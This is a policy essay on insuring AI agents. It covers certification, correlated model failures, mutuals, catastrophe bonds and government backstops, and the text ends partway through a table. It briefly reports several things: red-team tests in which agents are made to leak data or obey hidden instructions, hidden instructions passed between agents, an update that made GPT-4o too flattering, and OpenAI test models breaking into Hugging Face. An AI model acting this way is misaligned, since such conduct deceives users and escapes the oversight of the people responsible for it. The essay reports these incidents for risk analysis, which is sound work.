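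Under an ordinary policy, the insurer might refuse a claim if the firm broke the conditions. The draft rule instead requires the insurer to pay the victim and then recover the money from the firm, which may not have it. The insurer therefore needs to discover breaches before an accident. It should also recover only where the breach contributed to the loss. Otherwise, a firm that missed one log check could have to repay the insurer for a theft that the check would not have prevented.

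### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

Inspecting every deployment this closely would be expensive, but a certificate that many insurers accepted would spread the cost. One candidate is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Trout. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million to build a combined insurance, audit and certification business. Its backers include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

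Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) lists six areas that the standard assesses: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Testers try to make the agent leak data, obey hidden instructions, invent facts or use its tools without permission. The standard also calls for a plan for AI failures and safeguards against particular faults, such as filters that limit invented facts by checking an answer against its sources.

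Certification to AIUC-1 usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps, helps the company close them and runs the technical tests, and then an outside auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year. AIUC-1 also changes every quarter, whereas Trout and colleagues expect ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to change about every five years. ISO 42001 requires reliability tests but, unlike AIUC-1, sets no pass mark.

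Schellman sells these audits and was the first firm AIUC authorised to carry them out. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises a similar service. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor. The company also chooses which agent to submit, and the standard does not define "AI agent". Documents alone can satisfy some controls that call for judgement, which makes box-ticking easy.

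Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, is most concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, approves the auditors and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* describes a maker of voice agents that gained cover along with its certificate. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. The strength of that incentive to be strict depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Underwriting agencies often sell policies on which other insurers pay the claims, and an agency in that position would mainly risk its reputation and future business by being lenient.

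Even an honest certificate would give the online retailer's insurer only part of the information it needs. It would show that the software firm's refund agent had passed its tests, but not that the retailer had given the agent access to bank details. An update released the day after a quarterly test could run for three months before the next test. A high pass rate would prove little, since AIUC helps applicants fix their problems first. A comparison of claims from certified and uncertified agents doing the same amount of work would be more useful, but none seems to be public yet.

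### Fewer deaths under anaesthesia

Insurers' most impressive precedent comes from American hospitals. When malpractice premiums for anaesthetists rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists responded with the Closed Claims Project, which collects insurers' confidential files on finished claims, looks for patterns and uses them to give advice. According to Trout and colleagues, doctors who followed the advice paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s.

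Pooling the insurers' files was useful because it brought together deaths from many hospitals. At the earlier death rate, a hospital that gave 5,000 anaesthetics a year would see one death every two years, which is too few to show a pattern.

It is much harder to tell how many lives the insurers saved. The project began only in the mid-1980s, so some of the improvement may have come before it. Hospitals were also adopting continuous blood-oxygen monitors, and drugs and training were improving. The doctors' own society did much of the project's work and deserves part of the credit. Trout and colleagues also report that death and permanent brain damage fell from 56 to 32 percent of claims, but that share would also fall if patients brought more claims for minor injuries.

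The record is better evidence for pooling claims than for cutting premiums, because a doctor who had already bought the new monitors would have received the same discount as one who bought them to save money. To measure the discount's effect, researchers would need to compare similar doctors who were and were not offered it.

An insurer of AI agents could copy the pooling, but its lessons would go out of date sooner because models change much faster than patients' bodies.

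### What cyber insurers achieved

Insurers judge their results by the loss ratio, the share of premiums they spend on claims. The best-performing quarter of the largest American cyber insurance groups had loss ratios averaging 29 percent below the market's, according to Trout and colleagues. The gap between the best and worst quarters of these groups widened by 21 percentage points in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that the better insurers prevented some attacks.

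But an insurer's loss ratio can improve even if the insurer prevents no attacks. Suppose it collects $10 million in premiums and pays $6 million in claims, a ratio of 60 percent. If it raises its prices by half and keeps its customers, the ratio falls to 40 percent. Turning away the riskiest firms would also lower the ratio, but those firms would suffer the same attacks with another insurer or with none.

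A survey of German businesses gives somewhat better evidence. Over four years, cyber losses rose by about 70 percent among insured firms and by 250 percent across the economy. The difference is encouraging, but the firms that insurers accepted may have been improving their security anyway. A more convincing study would follow the same firms before and after their insurer demanded a new security control.

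*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives a much gloomier account. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, in the hope that insurers would spread good security practices. Instead, insurers relied on long questionnaires about whether a company used measures such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The answers could easily fail to show that the company had left it off for some old accounts. Most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security saved little.

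Trout replies that insurers have learned since then, and that they now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Each account may be right about a different period. Trout and colleagues accept that if insurers had agreed on minimum requirements, they could have spread multi-factor authentication much earlier and softened the ransomware surge.

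Insurers of agents would have one advantage over cyber insurers, whose cover can encourage crime because an insured victim is better able to pay a ransom. Criminals gain nothing when an agent deletes the wrong file by accident, though thieves will certainly try to trick agents that make payments.

### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that insurers are sometimes better placed than governments to make people behave safely, because they have better ways to collect the information that good standards require. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they pointed out that government regulators are not paid for performance. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, identified seven kinds of regulation among the tools liability insurers use to control risk.

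Sceptics answer that insurance makes a firm less careful, and that the insurer's conditions mostly serve to restore some of the lost care. On this view, the fair comparison is with the same firm before it had insurance.

The two property managers from the earlier example show when this objection holds. The company with $8 million in assets would have hired an engineer to check its agent if it had no insurance, so a policy that requires an engineer only restores a check that full cover would have led it to drop. The company with $1 million would not have hired one even without insurance, so the same condition makes its tenants safer. Trout reviews research on insurance and similarly concludes that insurers can reduce harm when firms had too little reason to be careful in the first place.

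The case for safety conditions is therefore strongest for small deployers whose agents can do great harm to other people. But these firms also buy some of the smallest policies. An insurer can spend $3,000 inspecting a customer that pays $100,000 a year, but not one that pays $4,000. For small firms, it will have to rely on cheap controls, such as payment caps that the bank enforces.

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may cope well with driverless cars, because crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough to study. They doubt insurers will do as well with agents, because agents' failures often stay secret and there is little agreement on which safeguards work. They would rather have regulators require companies to report harm and test their systems. Their doubts seem justified for a software filter meant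 to catch dangerous requests, but less so for a payment cap, because an insurer can calculate the most it will lose without knowing why the agent failed.

### Insurers or licensed auditors

Some legislators would have private auditors do the checking instead. Weil describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would make the largest frontier developers hire licensed auditors to examine their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law that lets the state approve up to five such organisations in a pilot. Their certificates would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely. A California bill that would have shielded developers from liability if they met private standards has failed.

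Weil expects auditors to become lenient if developers choose and pay them, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could withdraw the licences of lenient auditors, but it would need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit. Governments want private auditors largely because they lack that expertise themselves.

An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so Weil would put insurers in charge of the checking and let them hire the auditors. Fire insurers did something similar in 1894, when they backed the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, but the people an AI agent harms often had no part in buying it.

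But competition can also make insurers lenient. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires because more accurate checks would have annoyed their customers. Suppose an inspection costs the insurer $3,000 and takes $2,000 of the customer's staff time. It prevents $4,000 of claims and $3,000 of harm above the policy limit that the customer could not pay for. The inspection is worth doing, because it prevents $7,000 of harm for $5,000. Yet a rival insurer that skipped it could save the customer $1,000 overall, counting staff time. A firm that buys insurance only because the law requires it would probably choose the rival.

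Weil still has the better argument about who should hire the auditor, but every insurer should also be held to a minimum level of inspection. Trout and colleagues would ask reinsurers to impose this minimum, though a regulator could do so more reliably. The regulator should also check whether audits ever change a customer's price or terms, because if they almost never do, insurers are paying for audits they barely use.

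An insurer has no more at stake than an auditor in a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks this large.

### What the insurer gets to see

An annual audit can miss a change made the following week. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use data from the model's supplier, which could reveal such changes. A supplier can see which version a customer is using, whether its safety filters are on and which tools the agent calls. Collecting these facts automatically would cost less than repeated audits, and customers would find them harder to misstate than answers on a form.

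The same records may contain bank details, medical information or a company's plans, and the people they describe never agreed to let an insurer read them. To check its four conditions, the accounting firm's insurer needs only the daily total sent to new accounts, the number of approvals, the model version and confirmation that the log is working. It could receive these in a monthly summary and ask for individual records only after a claim or a warning sign, such as a sudden rise in new accounts.

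Summaries can be sensitive too. A supplier's data might show that a customer-service agent had started giving financial advice, which an insurer would want to know. But the data might also reveal a new product before its launch, so the insurer should not be allowed to share it or use it for anything except managing the risk. A close study of how a model reached its decision could also expose suppliers' own secrets.

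Trout and colleagues would charge less to firms that give testers deeper access. This is reasonable when access reveals something about the risk, but a law firm could pay more because it owes its clients confidentiality. An independent tester could examine the firm's agent under a duty of secrecy and send the insurer only the results.

### When lawyers control the investigation

Cyber insurers offer a 24-hour phone line and a list of experts who can help during an attack. A similar service for agents would need engineers who can switch an agent off or return it to an earlier version. The service could have helped the retailer's customers only if somebody had noticed the problem before Monday, so the policy might also require an automatic alert when an agent behaves unusually.

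Once the agent has stopped, the insurer can find out why it failed. Trout and colleagues recommend looking beyond the technical fault to the company's decisions, as air accident investigators do. If the accounting firm's clerk approved a false account, for example, investigators should ask how many other requests the clerk had to handle that day.

Schwarcz and Wolff report that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because claimants could use the information in court. Trout describes cases in which such lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the policyholder. The policyholder then cannot easily fix the weakness, and the insurer loses the evidence it needs to tell whether its discounts reward controls that prevent claims.

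The draft rule removes part of the motive for secrecy, since victims no longer have to prove fault for covered losses. Some motive remains because victims can still sue over losses above the policy limit, developers still have to pay when they were at fault, and every deployer would like to avoid a higher premium.

Trout and his critics both support laws that require disclosure. For agents, a legislature could require a short factual report, within 60 days of any large claim, on what the agent did, which model version it used and which safeguards were working. The confidentiality of lawyers' advice would not cover these facts. If many large claims still closed without a stated technical cause, the regulator would have good reason to suspect that lawyers were keeping the findings out of the file.

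## Providing for losses that strike many policyholders at once

Payment caps and approval checks make each agent safer, but an insurer can still lose heavily if thousands of its customers use the same faulty model. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for their exposure to correlated losses, which reach many policyholders together because they share a cause. A compulsory scheme would increase this risk by bringing in deployers who now have no cover and who mostly rely on the same few models.

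### Why selling more policies does not help

In a hypothetical example, an insurer sells 1,000 policies with a limit of $1 million each, and each has a 1 percent chance of a full loss in any year. The insurer expects ten losses, or $10 million in claims. If the losses are independent, low claims from some policyholders tend to offset high claims from others. Even in the worst year out of 200, a standard that European regulators use, the insurer would pay about $19 million.

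If there is also a 1 percent chance each year that a faulty model update causes a full loss on half the policies, expected claims rise only to about $15 million, but the 1-in-200-year total rises to about $505 million.

The insurer needs enough capital to cover the gap between expected claims and that total. If investors want 8 percent a year on the capital, and the insurer has no other costs, these are the premiums:

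| | Expected claims | 1-in-200-year claims | Yearly cost of capital | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $10 million | $19 million | $0.7 million | $10,700 |
| One model that can hit half the policies | $15 million | $505 million | $39.2 million | $54,200 |
| Ten models that fail separately | $15 million | $68 million | $4.2 million | $19,200 |

The shared fault makes the premium about five times as high. Nearly three-quarters of the new premium pays for capital that the insurer will not need in most years.

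In the last row, the insurer's customers are spread evenly over ten models, and each model has its own 1 percent chance of a fault that hits half its users. Expected claims are the same as with one model, but two models rarely fail in the same year.

With ten times as many customers, the premium for independent losses would fall to about $10,200. The premium with one shared model would stay at $54,200. Xu and colleagues give the general result. Let q be the chance of a shared fault, S the average loss per policy in a year when one happens, and I the average loss in an ordinary year. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss approaches:

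q(1 − q)(S − I)²

The number of policies does not appear in the expression, so the insurer cannot reduce this risk by selling more policies. In the example, where q is 0.01, S is $505,000 and I is $10,000, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) never falls below about $49,000 per policy. If losses were independent, it would be about $3,100 with 1,000 policies and $310 with 100,000.

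The 1-in-200-year standard can also understate the danger. If the shared fault had a 1-in-250 chance, the 1-in-200-year total would drop to about $21 million. An insurer with that much money would meet the standard but still go bankrupt if the fault occurred. Nobody can tell a 1-in-100 chance from a 1-in-250 chance for a six-month-old model, so a regulator should also ask insurers what a fault in each major model would cost them.

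### What agents have in common

The largest shared dependency is the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80 percent of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering, and withdrew it a week later after many users complained that it reinforced delusions. An update that made a model more prone to payment errors could spread just as fast. Developers can also retire a model, and many businesses then have to switch to a different one at about the same time.

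Other causes of correlated losses lie outside the model:

- Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60 percent of the cloud computing that agents run on. An outage mostly hurts the deployers themselves, so it threatens liability insurers less than a fault that makes agents act wrongly.
- Many agents use the same tools. Researchers found a flaw that could expose customer records through any agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce.
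- Some weaknesses affect nearly all models, such as hidden instructions that one agent passes to the next. Trout and colleagues report only demonstrations of such attacks, with no major loss so far.
- One appeal court ruling can increase what every policyholder owes. Unexpected changes in the law helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. The draft rule would reduce this danger for the losses it covers, because payment would no longer depend on what a court considers reasonable care.

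Agents can also harm each other's users by interacting. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent accepts another's mistake as valid input and builds on it. If both run the same model, the second is less likely to catch the mistake, because they tend to have the same blind spots. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves that some shared risk can remain even if every agent runs a different model and suffers independent shocks. This happens through a form of herding, like a bank run, in which agents react to each other and the strength of their reactions varies with the conditions around them.

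Trout and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. Each large developer offers several kinds of model, developers fix flaws quickly, and most companies that build agents keep a backup from another supplier. But a backup helps only if somebody notices that the first model has failed. An outage is obvious within minutes, whereas a model that misreads one invoice in 50 could do damage for weeks.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

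To charge the $19,200 premium, an insurer needs models that fail separately. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. In a group of 71, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In a larger group of 349, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the most accurate models shared many errors even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore cause fewer losses, but those losses may be more closely linked.

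The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so the figure does not measure error, but it shows how one rejected applicant could end up with similar claims against many employers.

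Other experiments found even stronger links:

- *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) ran pairs of agents on the same missions. With the same model, one agent failed 39.4 percent of them and the other 37.2 percent. Both would have failed together on 14.6 percent if their failures had been independent, but they did so on 36.3 percent. Models from different companies had weaker links. Even in the weakest case, the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times as high when the other had failed.
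- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent.
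- *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of 224 programming problems in which researchers combined programs from five models by majority vote. This achieved less than half the gain in reliability that independent errors would have allowed.

All these experiments gave different models the same task, and every model may fail a hard task simply because it is hard. An insurer's customers use their agents for different tasks, so the 36.3 percent figure does not mean that a third of them would claim at the same time. The results are most relevant when many agents receive the same input, such as a forged invoice that a thief sends to thousands of businesses. If the invoice fools one model, it will probably fool others. A bad update, however, reaches only the users of the developer that released it.

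Spreading customers across several suppliers should therefore protect an insurer fairly well against bad updates, but much less against a trick that works on every model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) adds that tests of single decisions miss how a mistake can grow in a financial market, where agents that make the same mistake also change the conditions they will all face next.

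### Low limits and exclusions

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) found no AI policy on the market designed to cover a failure of one model that harms many customers at once. Insurers and governments have several ways to deal with such a loss. This table shows how each would apply to the $500 million fault in the example.

| Remedy | Who bears the loss | Effect on care |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limit of $100,000 | Insurer pays $50 million; deployers and victims bear the rest | Deployers with few assets have little at stake |
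| Exclusion for model failures | Deployers and victims | Insurers have less reason to check which model a customer uses |
| Industry mutual | All members | Members have a reason to monitor each other |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, if the bond's conditions are met | Riskier companies pay more, if investors can recognise them |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers | Everyone takes less care, unless the government charges for the risk |

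Low limits keep the insurer solvent by leaving victims undercompensated. An insurer could instead cap its total payment for any one fault. A $100 million cap would pay each of the 500 victims 20 cents on the dollar, and none of them could have known about the cap in advance.

Trout and colleagues think that excluding failures of the underlying model from coverage is the most workable approach for now. Insurers can measure and influence how a deployer sets up its agent, but a deployer cannot control a fault at OpenAI or Google.

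However, the exclusion would seriously undermine the proposal. An insurer can recover from a model developer only what it has already paid to a victim. If the policy excludes model failures, the insurer pays nothing for them and has nothing to recover. It would still pay for losses caused by the deployer's own settings, but it may then have no claim against a developer. The exclusion would therefore remove the losses for which legislators would have created the right of recovery, and insurers would put no pressure on model developers to fix their products.

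This exclusion would also bring back the dispute over blame that the insurer-pays-first rule is meant to avoid. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether a model's error or a bad setting caused a loss. The insurer would have a strong incentive to blame the model and pay nothing.

A statute should therefore bar insurers from using the exclusion against victims. It could let insurers pass the cost to a pool once a single fault has caused, say, $50 million in claims. The pool would also take over the right of recovery, which might make recovery more effective because one large claim is more worth pursuing than many small ones.

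The law would have to define what counts as a single fault. After the attack on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether it counted as one event or two. For agents, a statute could count all losses from the same defect in the same model version within a set period as one event. Losses from a trick that worked on several models would need a separate definition.

### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

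In a mutual, the policyholders own the insurer and pay for each other's losses. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes compulsory mutuals for finance, healthcare and human resources. Suppliers and deployers would have to join once they passed a threshold, such as 10,000 AI employment decisions a year. Victims would claim from the mutual without proving fault, and the mutual would then recover the money from any member whose negligence caused the harm.

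The model is the shipowners' clubs, which began in 1855 and now insure more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share any claim above $10 million. They also buy reinsurance that covers single claims up to $3.1 billion, and members have promised to contribute more if needed, which brings the total to about $9 billion. In Afroze's version, each mutual would pay claims up to $50 million itself. All the mutuals would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would cover anything higher.

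Shipping is an imperfect comparison because ships seldom sink together, so the other clubs can usually afford to help. A faulty model could cause losses at banks, hospitals and recruiters in the same week, and each mutual would be asking the others for money when they had none to spare. The thresholds could also fail to spread the cost. If one mutual received five hundred claims of $1 million each, every claim would fall below $50 million, and it would have to pay the entire $500 million unless the rules treated them as a single loss.

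An advantage of mutuals is that members have a reason to keep one another careful, because one member's carelessness costs the others money. The shipowners' clubs inspect ships and can charge a badly run member more or refuse to cover it. This works among companies that understand each other's business, but a small retailer would have neither the time nor the skill to check how a hospital uses its AI agent. Trout and colleagues suggest a separate mutual for the frontier developers, which have that skill. But there are few such developers, and they might be reluctant to show their systems to rivals.

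Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put money into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, the trust pays the money to the insurer; otherwise, the investors get it back.

A model failure is much harder to define than a hurricane of a certain strength. A bond that paid out after a 24-hour outage would pay when agents stopped working, but not when they kept working and spent a weekend sending money to the wrong people. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* says these bonds do not yet exist for AI because there is no accepted trigger.

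AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that such bonds could also force AI companies to adopt tougher safety standards. The article discloses that Daniel Reti, who wrote it with Weil, runs a start-up that measures AI risk and so could gain from a market in it. Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could judge the risk without the same expensive tests that insurers need, because AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. The bonds would probably add only a little cover, since they provide about 0.5 percent of it in cyber insurance.

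### Nuclear power and terrorism

The American scheme for nuclear accidents combines several of these remedies. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $13 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that point and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims, although Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying for anything beyond the cap.

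Trout and colleagues credit the scheme with giving insurers the confidence to enter the market, and report that it has earned the government a modest profit. The shared layer gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others operate. But no accident has required payments from that layer, so nobody knows how readily the owners would pay.

The United States has more than 90 reactors, and an accident at one does not damage the rest. By contrast, three companies dominate business use of AI. If one of them caused a $13 billion loss that it could not pay, the other two would have to cover most of it, possibly just as their share prices were falling and customers were abandoning AI.

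Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary policies at no extra charge. Afterward, they began excluding it. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their loans, and major construction projects stopped until the government intervened. A similar withdrawal of cover for AI agents would be worse if that insurance were compulsory, because deployers that lost it would have to switch their agents off.

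Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in 2002. Insurers pay a first share of the losses from a certified attack, and the government pays most of the rest, up to an annual programme cap of $100 billion. The government charges no premium in advance. Trout and colleagues call this a straight subsidy and cite a 2011 study by Michel-Kerjan and Raschky as evidence that it has caused moral hazard. An insurer with free protection has less reason to avoid covering too many buildings in one city, or too many agents that depend on one model.

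In the earlier example, suppose insurers pay the first $50 million of a shared fault and the government pays the other $450 million. If the government charges nothing, the premium falls from $54,200 to about $14,100. If it charges the expected cost of its promise, $4,500 per policy, the premium is about $18,600. Most of the saving remains because the government does not need to set aside $450 million in advance. Charging for the backstop therefore costs deployers little, and they still pay for the risk they create.

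The government could also charge more for models with many users, because a fault in one of them would cost more. This would encourage insurers and deployers to spread their business across more models. But the most popular model might also be the safest, and a surcharge could push some deployers towards a less safe one.

### Who would provide the backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop modelled on Price-Anderson and introduce it in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents that would give insurers the figures they need to set prices. This order makes sense for pricing, but a large loss could occur before the database has much in it. Congress would then have to design a scheme in a hurry, as it did after the September 11 attacks.

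*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that a government scheme will come last, because no shared AI failure has yet been costly enough to force one. It predicts that in the near term insurers will cap or exclude losses from failures at AI suppliers, and some industries will experiment with mutuals. If that is right, a legislator who makes insurance compulsory cannot wait for the market to cover shared faults.

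In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposed that the government insure developers against the largest losses. Developers would have to take part and pay fees that reflected their risk. Because there is no history of such disasters, the government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers' own staff. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that were more common than the experts had predicted, which would give each expert a reason to answer honestly if the others did. But developers want low fees, and staff who agreed in advance to understate the danger could defeat the method.

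Weil would make every frontier developer liable for a share of the losses from any catastrophe that one of them caused, with a public backstop for losses above that. Friedman (2025) also favours collective liability, because it would encourage AI companies to monitor each other. Collective liability would also make more money available to pay each claim, but it could be unfair to a careful company, which might have no power to stop a careless rival.

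A compulsory pool of insurers, backed by a government guarantee that insurers pay for, is probably the best way to cover losses of ordinary size from faults that many policyholders share. Each insurer should keep a large enough share of every loss to care which models its customers use. Developers' collective liability would be better reserved for disasters too large for the pool.

### Losses that no fund could pay

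Trout and colleagues put the limit of private insurance somewhere above the low tens of billions of dollars. A government can cover larger losses, but its capacity is also limited. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and argues that a disaster involving AI could cost as much or more. In the most extreme cases, there might be no working courts to award damages.

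Even the richest developer could not pay full compensation for such a disaster. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposed that courts make developers pay for the danger earlier, through punitive damages. Courts would award these on top of compensation when a system did limited harm in a way that could easily have ended in catastrophe.

Suppose a way of running an AI system has a 1 percent chance of causing a near miss and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 million. If a court awarded $100 million in punitive damages after each near miss, the developer would expect to pay 1 percent of that, which is also $1 million. Because the developer could afford that award, it would have a reason to spend up to $1 million on removing the danger.

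The one-in-a-million figure is hard to establish. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion, and neither a jury nor the experts advising it would have a good way to choose between the two estimates. When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, Weil saw the same failures of containment that could lead to the gravest disasters. Another expert could reasonably reply that breaking into a company's computers is very far from killing millions of people.

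American law would also be an obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the near miss had done $1 million of harm, an award of $100 million would be 100 times the compensation. Weil and colleagues suggest that insurers could cover liability for near misses, which would give them a reason to look for such dangers. But some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. Weil wants larger punitive awards, but others would limit or ban them to make AI liability easier to insure.

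The most practical objection is that a near miss is easy to hide. A possible $100 million award would discourage companies from reporting one, so other developers would not learn from it. Legislators could sharply reduce the award for companies that report promptly and reserve the full amount for those that conceal a near miss. This would weaken the link between the award and the size of the danger, but courts could not measure that danger very precisely anyway.

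## Finding insurers to sell the cover and enforcing the duty

A duty to insure works as a ban wherever nobody sells the cover. The online retailer would have to switch off its refund agent if every insurer turned it down, however safe the agent was. CSIS gives an example from shipping. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance. When the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, most of the world's tankers stopped carrying the oil and Iran's exports plummeted.

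A legislator therefore needs to know what insurers will sell before deciding what businesses must buy.

### The market in late 2026

Most of today's cover for agents is unintentional. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was "silent", meaning it came from policies that do not mention AI and so may cover its mistakes by default. Insurers did not account for the risk from agents when they priced these policies, and many now want to stop covering it.

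Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for AI exclusions. It comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy forms for much of the industry. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. By April, state regulators had approved over 80 percent of the requests. (Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private checks on AI, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends such checks.)

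AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but told regulators it had no current plans to do so. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Cyber insurers have mostly clarified how their existing wording applies to AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Their policies still cover conventional breaches caused by an agent. Cover is doubtful when an agent does damage with access its owner gave it, because most cyber policies are written for intrusions.

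ISO's broadest form excludes injury, property damage and claims such as defamation whenever they arise from generative AI. It defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, which would include an agent built on a language model. General liability policies rarely pay for purely financial losses anyway, so the form would hurt the property manager whose agent controls fire alarms much more than the retailer whose customers lost money.

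The insurer W.R. Berkley has a wider exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover just because a claimant's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint. A statute could ban such terms from compulsory policies, but insurers could then refuse to sell those policies.

### Three policies for agents

A few specialists do sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks. These policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. CSIS estimates that one customer can buy at most $25 million to $50 million of cover.

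In November 2026, the cyber insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American firms, to go on sale on January 1, 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy covers an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, skipping a required approval or exposing data. It can pay for the firm's own losses, including money sent to the wrong person, and for claims by others. The listed claims are for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, injury and property damage.

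That list seems to leave out the retailer's customers, whose loss was stolen money. However, Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, reports one of Cowbell's own examples, in which a bookkeeping agent uses old tax rates and clients sue over the penalties. That loss is also purely financial, so a buyer would need to check the exact wording. Neither article gives a limit for the new policy. Cowbell offers up to $10 million on a cyber policy with explicit AI cover, but only to companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion.

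Testudo, which sells through the Lloyd's of London market, covers only claims that others make against the policyholder, including claims for financial loss and leaked data. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a trade association of insurance agents, reports that Testudo wants to insure businesses that use AI bought from others, but not yet companies that sell or customise it. The retailer might qualify, but the software firm that built its agent would not. The policy is also "claims-made", so it pays only if the claim arrives while the policy is in force. If a customer of the retailer discovered a leak two years later, the retailer might no longer have cover.

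AIUC instead sells to companies that supply agents. It claims to cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. To get its policy, the voice-agent company ElevenLabs had to pass AIUC's certification, which included more than 5,000 adversarial tests.

Nothing in these descriptions suggests that any of the three would pay victims without proof of fault, which the draft rule requires. Cowbell also sells on a "non-admitted" basis, so state regulators have not approved the policy's terms, and the state funds that protect customers of failed insurers generally do not cover it. A legislator could refuse to count such policies towards the duty, but that would shut out some of the insurers most willing to experiment.

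### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. It found that AI failed three criteria, raised some difficulty on five and little on one, though it described these ratings as subjective.

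| Criterion | What the insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
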